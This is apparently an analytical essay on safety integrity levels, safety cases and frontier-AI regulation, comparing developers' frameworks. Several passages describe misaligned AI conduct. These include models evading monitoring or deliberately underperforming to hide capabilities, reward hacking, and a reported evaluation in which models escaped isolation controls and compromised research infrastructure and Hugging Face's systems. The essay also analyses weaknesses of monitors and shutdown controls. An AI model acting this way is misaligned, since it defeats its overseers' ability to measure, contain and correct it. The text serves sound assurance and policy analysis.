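In the 1990s, the British Ministry of Defence's standards Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56 assigned integrity levels to software and required mathematical proofs for the most critical software. In 2004 the Ministry replaced these prescriptions with a duty to present a safety case, in which the quantity and quality of evidence had to match the risk, the complexity of the system and how unfamiliar its circumstances were. The unfamiliarity criterion is useful for learned components because it calls for more evidence about a new technology even if the possible harm is no worse.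 JSP 936, the Ministry's directive on dependable AI from November 2024, adds duties specific to AI, such as naming the people responsible for it.

The approaches would have dealt differently with the construction worker whom SMIRK's safety cage kept rejecting. A prescribed list might have required test figures of both sexes and several ages, which Borg and colleagues already had. An objective to show that the data are representative would have required them to explain what "representative" means on a country road, which might have led them to consider occupation. Under a duty to argue, the outcome would have depended on whether an assessor thought of occupation, and Greenwell and colleagues found that two reviewers of the same safety case often notice different flaws.

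| Approach | Examples | Main advantage | Main weakness for learned components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks for each level | MIL-STD-882E, IEC 61508, Nagy's list | Buyers can put the work in a contract and check that it was done. | The tasks may be impossible, out of date or irrelevant to the real weakness. |
| Objectives for each level | DO-178C, EASA's concept paper | Developers can adopt new methods without waiting for a new standard. | Nobody has agreed how much evidence meets an objective such as "representative data". |
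| An argument and an assessor | UL 4600, Def Stan 00-56 | The evidence can fit the particular system. | The level of rigour depends on the assessor's skill and independence. |

Tasks can be as negotiable as arguments. The JS-SSA guide, *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E*, allows the buyer and the developer to agree that a task does not apply at a given level. Its example is a project that reviews only its most critical safety requirements because the budget and schedule are tight. It also lists a safety case among the documents that a customer can request, so a contract can include both tasks and an argument.

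### What the standards bodies are changing

Most of these bodies are now rewriting their standards for AI. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, covers both malfunctions and limits of performance. It describes properties of AI systems that a developer can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains. It concentrates on machine learning but does not cover particular methods in detail, such as the deep neural networks that most pedestrian detectors use.

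A PAS is a provisional specification that ISO can publish faster than a full standard. ISO marked this one for revision in February 2026 and abandoned two proposals for provisional successors. In October it registered a project for a full standard in several parts. Part 1 of *Road Vehicles — AI Safety* will supply the definitions, and Part 2 will set general requirements for any kind of AI. Later parts will cover the details for machine learning. Parts 1 and 2 were both at the first stage of drafting, so carmakers will have to work from the provisional text for some time.

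For other industries, the starting point is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), or TR 5469. A catalogue still listed it as current in August 2026. It sorts AI technology into three classes:

- Class I: existing safety standards are enough.
- Class II: existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify other methods that reduce the risk sufficiently.
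- Class III: nobody has identified such methods.

The contents list published by Standards Australia shows an annex on which of IEC 61508's software techniques apply to AI. Such an annex is more useful than a general warning against AI, because developers can keep using the techniques that still work.

TR 5469 only gives information, but its successor, TS 22440, will set requirements. These will cover AI inside a safety function, conventional functions that keep an AI system safe, and AI tools that help engineers develop safety functions. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body, describes the first part of TS 22440. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which gives examples, was a committee draft whose comment period closed in April 2026.

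The third edition of IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, will depend on this work. A 2025 draft of its general part applies the standard to class I technology, and to class II technology together with the extra requirements in TS 22440. The software part reached its final draft in June 2026 and will include a separate annex on data-driven systems. Voting on the hardware part closed on 13 November.

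This is a clear improvement on "not recommended", but a developer has a set of requirements to follow only if the pedestrian detector is put in class II, since class III has none. The choice between the two classes depends on whether suitable methods exist to reduce the risk, and somebody has to argue that from evidence for each detector.

The American military standard, MIL-STD-882E, has changed least. A speaker at a 2023 conference of NDIA, a defence industry association, noted that it contained no guidance on AI. The Department of Defense amended the standard in September 2023, and that version, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), was still current in June 2026. According to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, engineers must assess the hazards of AI and autonomous weapons as part of the usual process, but this requirement does not give them a method. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in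 *MIL-STD-882E*, report that a working group had listed 62 gaps in the standard and was still considering whether to revise it, cancel it or adopt a civilian one. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) recommends borrowing from the automotive standard because the military one defines few specific measures for each level of risk. That would help with ordinary software, but engineers would also take on the automotive standard's problems with learned components.

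### Whether AI needs integrity levels

Some engineers want a safety integrity level for AI itself. Levels make the required effort predictable. A company bidding for a contract can estimate the cost of a fixed list of tasks, but not of satisfying an assessor it has never met. Levels also protect safety engineers inside a company, who can point to the standard when a manager wants to cut a test.

IEC 61508 also sets a limit on dangerous failures for each level. Engineers can estimate a learned component's error rate, so they could give it a share of that limit, as they do for a valve or a sensor. SIL 1 allows a safety function that is needed less than once a year to fail in up to one case in ten. Few drivers come close to hitting a pedestrian more than once a year, so SMIRK's 7% limit on misses would fall within SIL 1.

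Functions in constant use face much stricter limits. Suppose a warehouse robot operates at SIL 2, which allows at most one dangerous failure in a million hours, and a network has to recognise a person in its path ten times an hour. Even if the whole limit were allotted to the network, it could fail at most once in ten million encounters. Showing this with 95% confidence would take 30 million encounters without a failure. The calculation is still worth doing, because the developer learns early on that the robot cannot rely on the network alone and needs something else, such as a laser scanner that stops it when anything comes close.

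*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Kläs, 2022) makes the opposing proposal, which comes from ExamAI, a German research project on how to test and audit AI. The paper focuses on autonomous machinery such as mobile robots, because the standards supporting Europe's machinery rules did not cover machine learning in safety functions. Adler and Kläs describe the traditional approach as using one set of rules to determine the level of rigour and another to select measures that match it, and they argue that this can hardly work for AI. They propose that developers instead choose measures for the particular system and use an assurance case to argue that these are sufficient.

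The strongest reason to agree is that a fixed list of measures works only if each measure has a fairly stable effect. Decades of experience suggest what a code review achieves in conventional software, but the same amount of extra training data may greatly improve one detector and do nothing for another, depending on what the existing data lacked. Adler and Kläs discussed the proposal at a workshop with people from industry, accident insurers and standards committees. Their discussion can show whether the idea seems workable, but not whether it would make machines safer.

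Levels specify how much evidence is enough, which an assurance case alone leaves open. If every developer argues from scratch that its own measures suffice, a persuasive company may win acceptance with less evidence than a careful one. The Nimrod safety case shows that an argument can provide little assurance when nobody enforces a minimum standard.

The two proposals conflict less than they seem to, because an integrity level is used both to express how much is at stake and to select the measures. Nagy and Sivapragasam's results suggest that integrity levels still work for expressing the stakes when components are learned, but not for selecting measures. A standard could therefore keep the levels, use them to set minimum amounts of evidence and independence, and leave the choice of methods to the assurance case.

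### An illustrative scale for learned components

The following illustrative scale shows what such a standard might specify at each level. No standards body has adopted it, and the numbers are round figures chosen to show how the requirements could rise together.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest failure rate claimed | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
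| Confidence in that claim | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| Independent tests without a failure | 16 | 230 | 3,000 | 46,000 |
| Data checks | Record the sources and the known gaps. | Also relabel a random sample, and report results for each group and condition. | Also collect fresh test data in the real operating conditions. | Also check the labels with a different kind of sensor. |
| Independence | A colleague outside the project | A separate team in the company | A separate organisation that can refuse approval | The same, plus a team paid to write a countercase |
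| Tolerated doubt | Open defeaters, if the case lists them | Investigated defeaters that the project manager accepts | Only doubts that someone outside the project accepts | The same, with an expiry date for each doubt |

The test volumes follow from the formula for failure-free testing, with each whole encounter counted as one test. There is no level 5 because testing a component to a stricter limit soon becomes impractical.

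A component's level should be the lowest it reaches in any row, so that a developer cannot make up for poor data by running many tests.

If levels 1 to 4 correspond to levels A to D in ISO 26262, the ratings given earlier mean that SMIRK's detector would need level 1 for missed pedestrians and level 3 for ghost braking. Engineers from another company verified the detector, which mostly meets the level 3 requirement for independence. But all the images came from a simulator, so the data checks fall short of level 3. The verification set contained only 40 runs with objects other than pedestrians, whereas level 3 requires 3,000 encounters, and the network made 23 false detections even with its safety cage. Level 1 is easier to reach, although the detector missed the construction worker roughly 9% of the time, which is close to the limit of 10%. Level 3 also includes the level 2 requirement to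 report each group separately, so the developers would have had to publish that figure themselves.

The scale would be hard to apply to a general-purpose model. Two road encounters on different days are reasonably independent, but there is no agreed definition of an independent test for a model that people use for tasks as different as poetry and programming. It is also unclear how to rate exposure when users keep creating new situations. Developers of frontier models therefore mostly use capability thresholds, which grade what a model can do rather than how often it fails.

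## What laws and developers' own rules ask of frontier AI

In industries with integrity levels, an engineer can look up how much checking a function needs. In 2025, Barrett and colleagues found no standard that specified how much assurance was enough for a given risk from a frontier model. Since then, California and the European Union have begun to apply laws on frontier AI, and OpenAI has published guidelines for safety cases. Developers now have to explain much more of their reasoning, but none of these laws or guidelines specifies how confident a developer must be that a model is safe, or how much testing would justify that confidence.

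### Who judges the evidence in California and Europe

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the division of work behind the law. Companies hold much of the expertise, so they design their own practices and disclose the evidence for them. Government bodies can then check the companies' claims. The developer is therefore the first to judge whether its evidence is sufficient, by a test it wrote itself.

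California can check a company's conduct only as precisely as the company's framework describes it, and Ziosi and colleagues list how much detail to require among the questions the state has to settle. Suppose one company promises "extensive testing" for dangerous biological knowledge, and another promises 300 tests by an outside team. If both stopped after 200 tests, an official could easily show that the second had broken its promise, but not the first. Unless California sets a minimum level of detail, a cautious company has a reason to promise less.

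New York and Illinois have adopted laws similar to California's. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an advocate of independent verification complains that all three states leave developers "grading their own homework". This is slightly unfair to California, where officials may check developers' work, though they have no agreed standard for what is good enough.

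The European Union's AI Act seems to go further, by regulating evidence as well as disclosure. According to *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026), Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols" that reflect the state of the art. But Vishwarupe and colleagues also cite the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that outside assessments were still limited and not standardised, so the standard the law refers to is still unfinished.

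A voluntary Code of Practice fills part of the gap, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) explains that the Code asks companies to justify their criteria for accepting each tier of risk, but leaves them discretion over what counts as an adequate justification. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. The Office can therefore check companies' own judgements, but it has no published level of evidence to apply, so two companies could satisfy it with very different amounts of testing.

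### Whether capability thresholds work like integrity levels

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its published framework under California's law and the public summary of its framework under the EU's. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, which includes cases where a developer cannot reliably shut down its model. For each risk except manipulation, it sorts models into three tiers by what they can do. In biology and chemistry, for example, a tier 2 model can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, while a tier 3 model can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one.

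OpenAI's framework contains several things that reviewers found missing from DeepMind's safety case on scheming. It defines severe harm, which includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. OpenAI also records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that justification. It treats the ability measured in a single round of tests as a minimum, because elicitation may improve later.

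OpenAI also reports that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. As in a safety case, this puts the burden of proof on the claim that the model is safe. The framework does not specify how confident OpenAI must be to rule out a crossing. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model above the threshold would have a one-in-100 chance per year of causing a severe incident if OpenAI released it without extra safeguards. If staff are 95% confident that the model is below the threshold, the risk from being wrong is one in 2,000 per year, and if they are 99.9% confident, it is one in 100,000. They could record the model as below the threshold in both cases, because the decision is a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

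Thresholds and integrity levels both grade danger, but they are used differently.

| | Integrity level | Capability tier in OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| What engineers grade | One function in a known setting | A general-purpose model |
| Basis for the grade | The harm a failure could cause | The model's performance in tests, with other evidence |
| What a higher grade changes | The development and checking work | The safeguards |
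| Who decides what each grade requires | A standards body | The company |
| Role of outsiders | Often fixed for each level | Advice from experts, "as available and appropriate" |

The third row matters most for rigour. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards in proportion to the risk, but it does not require stronger evidence that a safeguard works for models in higher tiers. In civil aviation, DO-178C requires far more independent verification at its highest level than at its lowest. An equivalent rule for frontier models might let a company test its own safeguards at tier 2 but, at tier 3, require testing by an outside team that can refuse approval.

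The second row creates another problem, because a model's tier depends largely on its test results. An engineer can grade a car's brakes from a description of what happens when they fail, so careless testing cannot lower the grade. But if testers give a model poor instructions, the model may be placed in too low a tier, and the company will then apply weaker safeguards. OpenAI's practice of treating uncertain cases as having crossed the threshold helps only if its staff notice that the tests were weak.

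Tests for loss of control become less reliable as the danger rises. OpenAI describes a tier 2 model as one that can reliably evade detection across various evaluation methods, including monitoring of its written reasoning. Such a model might be able to hide the abilities that would put it in tier 2, so a model well above the tier could score as poorly as one just below it. OpenAI reasonably calls most of these tiers exploratory, but a company needs evidence other than test scores to use the tiers safely. Records of earlier versions would help, since a gradual rise in measured ability followed by a sudden drop would be suspicious.

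### OpenAI's safety cases for training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" but doubted that they could soon be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

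The timing partly answers Feakins and colleagues, who complained that frontier safety cases begin only when the model is finished. A document that staff must complete before a training run can still change the run. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, it has to cover three areas:

- **Training:** Staff and AI agents look for flawed exercises that reward a model for cheating. They also track whether the model recognises tests and adapts its behaviour to them.
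- **Containment:** The company secures both the closed environment in which a model works and the infrastructure around it, and teams keep attacking them to find weaknesses. Records of what the model did must be impossible to alter.
- **Monitoring:** Automatic monitors look for known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the training run pauses.

After the training team writes its case, a colleague writes a "dissent report", looking for weaknesses in the argument and estimating the risk separately. The team must reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can stop the run. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors must have enough access to check it. The company must also have a plan to pause every run that depends on the case if someone discovers a problem that could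 invalidate it, such as a new security flaw.

The dissent report resembles the countercase that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, and the duty to reply keeps the team from ignoring it. The plan to pause handles a serious defeater much as Assurance 2.0 does. These rules are stronger than a general promise to consider risks.

They also have weaknesses. An engineer can keep the run going by acknowledging an alert without resolving it. The author of the dissent report and the leaders with a veto all work for the company that wants the model. Three vetoes also provide less protection if everyone relies on the same document than if each review is independent. If each of three reviewers had an independent 50% chance of noticing a flaw, at least one would notice it 87.5% of the time. But if the training team had left the crucial test result out of the case, all three would probably miss it.

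The guidelines do not set a level of confidence for the senior leaders to apply. When OpenAI published them, it was still working on a framework to codify its practices, and 卜 reports that the company was still putting them into effect. For now, a case is convincing enough if none of the leaders uses a veto.

Other developers have found that they can at least write such an argument for a current model. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a speaker describes how his team identified nine pathways to harm and explained in a couple of pages each why the risk was low. Working with a real model made some constraints clearer than the team's earlier exercises on hypothetical models had. A couple of pages can be enough to state an argument, but the evidence takes up far more space, as it did for SMIRK.

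OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, gives a fuller account of the company's safeguards. It divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release, with a review before each move to wider use. During research, the company keeps models in closed environments. Before and during internal use, it tests their alignment and monitors them closely, and for public release it adds protection against large-scale misuse. These stages are sensible because a mistake in a closed environment should do less damage than the same mistake after release. The company can therefore start with less evidence and demand more as exposure grows.

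Some of OpenAI's safeguards are specific enough to test. The Japanese news article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that training takes place without an internet connection and that OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. To show with 95% confidence that it meets that limit at least 99 times in 100, the company would need about 300 successful drills in a row, under conditions that resemble a real emergency. Drills on an idle system would be weak evidence that it could stop a model that is actively interfering with the controls.

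OpenAI reports in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that its models, running with reduced safeguards in an internal cyber evaluation, got past the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. A safety case written before that evaluation would have needed a claim that the isolation would hold, and the incident would have refuted it.

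### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind compare

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates the idea of safety policies with capability thresholds to 2023 and reports that twelve developers now have such policies. Developers typically evaluate models during training and before and after deployment, and they reserve the right to change their policies as they learn more.

Anthropic's policy emphasizes a published argument. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that the April 2026 version commits the company to publishing risk reports with as few redactions as possible and to giving outside reviewers a private version. Readers can then object, as METR did to Anthropic's staff survey. The policy did not prevent weak evidence from reaching the reviewers, but it gave them a chance to find it.

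Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches a "critical capability level" needs a safety case review before its external launch. For some abilities in AI research, the company also applies the review to large-scale internal use. Of the three developers' policies, this is the closest to an integrity level, since a higher grade triggers additional assurance work. However, the framework does not specify how good that work has to be, so the outside reviewers of DeepMind's scheming case had to work that out for themselves.

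The three companies therefore rely on different checks. OpenAI has internal dissent and vetoes, Anthropic has outside readers, and DeepMind has a trigger for a safety case. A developer could adopt all of these, and they would reinforce each other, because an outside reader could see the dissent report and ask why the leaders had overruled it. Even then, the developer would decide for itself how much doubt to accept.

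### Proposals to let someone else decide

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) argues that the government, accountable to Parliament, should ultimately decide which risks society accepts and which safeguards those risks require. The committee lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including definitions of acceptable risk, independent verification of safety claims, evidence of safety before release, and a power to stop deployment.

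Britain has no law on frontier AI safety, and the AI Security Institute is not a regulator. The institute depends on voluntary cooperation, so it has no guarantee that it will see a model before release or that anyone will act when its assessment differs from the company's. For example, Martino Lena reports that Anthropic did not give the institute access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before releasing it. The committee is right to list acceptable risk and independent verification as separate gaps, because without a definition of acceptable risk, an outside tester with full access can report what a model does but cannot say whether it passes.

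Several American proposals would fill both gaps, with different people in charge.

| Proposal | Who would set the acceptable risk | Who would check |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | A federal AI standards centre, with the White House science office, security agencies and outside experts | Licensed private verifiers |
| ARI's framework | The government | The government, possibly with help from accredited private verifiers |
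| Common hazard scale | Federal agencies and national laboratories | Federal examiners stationed inside the companies |

A commentary in Fortune (2026) supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill under which licensed verifiers would test whether a company's framework keeps catastrophic risk within acceptable limits. This is much harder to judge than whether the company followed its framework, but it is the right question because a company can faithfully follow a poor framework. The danger is that a verifier may be formally independent but not in practice, like the adviser on the Nimrod safety case. Licensing would help if the government withdrew licences for careless reviews.

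ARI's *Frontier AI Framework* (2026) gives private verifiers a smaller role. Government examiners would confirm both that a developer follows its framework and that the framework is adequate, and only the government could impose binding consequences. Another, more practical reason to involve the state is its access to classified information. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* recommends that evaluators consult agencies that hold such information when it is relevant to a model's release. OpenAI's own framework acknowledges that nobody can fully study the development of nuclear weapons outside a classified setting. A developer may therefore be unable to tell whether its test tasks on that subject resemble the real difficulties, in which case its inability argument would lack a necessary premise.

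*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) comes closest to proposing integrity levels. It would have federal agencies publish a scale of AI hazards within six months. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and each level would have required safeguards. It would follow the categories for American nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. With a common scale, companies could no longer give similar models different grades merely because their thresholds differed.

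The comparison with biosafety is limited because laboratory staff usually know which organism they are working with and can look up its level, whereas a developer has to discover what a new model can do. A scale for AI would therefore have to specify both the safeguards for each level and how thoroughly a developer must test a model before assigning it a low level. The proposed examiners could help with this, because they would have full access to the models and would be present during development, when there is still time to ask for better tests.

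### Making the evidence open to challenge

Vishwarupe and colleagues observe that researchers who publish modest claims about machine learning usually share their data and code, but companies withhold most of what others would need to check a claim that a frontier model is safe. For example, a developer may report that an outside team found the model gave no dangerous help with biological weapons "above threshold". A reader cannot judge this without knowing the test procedure, what the tests covered, and where the threshold was set and why.

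They propose that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, require an inventory of every such claim in a paper. For each claim, authors would state its scope, the material needed to check it and the sources of uncertainty. Authors who disclosed more could make stronger claims.

| Disclosure | What others can examine | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Prompts, code, scoring rules and the exact model version, with instructions for repeating the test | An ordinary scientific conclusion |
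| Controlled | The same kind of material, but only for a confidential panel or approved auditors | A strong but qualified conclusion |
| Restricted | A public statement of the claim and of why nobody outside can check it | Background only, not a claim that a model is below a threshold or ready for release |

The last row is the best idea in the proposal, because it lets a company keep dangerous material secret only if the company makes a weaker claim. Regulators could apply the same rule to safety cases. METR's November assessment of Anthropic, with its redacted evidence, would then count as controlled disclosure.

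A conference can enforce its rules only on the papers it receives, and a company can publish a safety claim on its own website instead. Reproducing a test is a good way to catch scoring errors and selective reporting, but it does not show that the test measures the right thing. If a model deliberately fails a task, other researchers who run the same task will see it fail again. Published prompts may also end up in the training data of later models, which would make the test easier to pass without the ability it is supposed to measure.

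Martino Lena is more concerned with choices that companies present as technical. When OpenAI measured the abilities of its model GPT-6 Astra, it counted refusals of dangerous requests as successes, assuming that the model could have done what it refused to do. In an invented example, a model completes 20 of 100 dangerous tasks, refuses 30 and fails 50. Its score is 50% if refusals count as successes, 20% if they count as failures and 29% if the testers leave them out. The model would cross a 40% threshold only if refusals counted as successes. OpenAI made the cautious choice, but the law did not require it.

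She proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points in a model's life where developers have to make such judgements. Each company would record what it decided at each point and on what principle. The Office could then ask companies that regularly differ from the rest to explain why. In another of her examples, OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor and released the model anyway, treating its alignment as the main safeguard. A safety case for that decision would include the sideclaim that alignment can make up for weaker monitoring, and a reviewer could ask for the evidence.

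A public list would let people compare developers' decisions but would not ensure that those decisions were good, since no developer would stand out if all of them chose the lenient option. The list would still cost little compared with embedded examiners, and the AI Office could use it to see where minimum requirements were most needed if it later wanted to set them.

### Whether fixed rules would age too quickly

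Martino Lena objects to fixed safety standards because the technology moves too fast for them. Ziosi and colleagues describe the same problem as a dilemma in which legislators may entrench rules that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. They see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for better rules later, which is a reasonable defence of a law that does not yet specify how much evidence is enough.

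Both developers' rules and legal definitions can go out of date. In August 2026, OpenAI admitted that its safety rules were outdated and began to rewrite them, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). California's law applies above 10²⁶ calculations in training, and the EU presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵. If better methods let a developer train an equally capable model with a twentieth of the computing power, a model that used to need 10²⁶ calculations would fall below both limits. Vishwarupe and colleagues would therefore also include any paper that reports tests for certain dangerous abilities, however small the model.

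But OpenAI's rewriting of its rules also shows that leaving the rules to developers does not keep them current. The company changed them after an unreleased model had gained access to external systems during internal tests, and it was deciding how strict to be while its own largest planned training run was on hold. A regulator might have been slower, but it would not have had that conflict of interest.

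OpenAI favours setting rules in stages, starting with safeguards that most people already agree on and adding stricter ones as capabilities grow. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, also commits the company to supporting mandatory national requirements based on capability. Setting rules in stages risks repeatedly postponing the hardest part. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a later proposal under which developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing shared limits. The proposal does not specify the exact threshold or how a developer would pass the check.

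ARI argues that standards should follow the best available safety science but never drop below a level already set. If a threat developed faster than the standards, the government could use an emergency power, subject to prompt court review. This works if the "level" means how much protection people get, but it would work badly if it meant particular tests, because developers would have to keep running a test even after models recognised it and it had lost its value.

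A law can avoid much of the problem by fixing the strength of the evidence and leaving the methods open. Advances in AI will not change how many failure-free tests it takes to support a claimed failure rate, but they will change which tests are realistic and whether those tests are independent of each other, so a regulator would have to update its guidance on those points often. There is not yet an agreed definition of an independent test for frontier models, which makes a numerical requirement premature for many claims. A regulator could still require every developer to state its confidence that a model is below a threshold, explain the basis for that figure, and have an outside team try to refute it.
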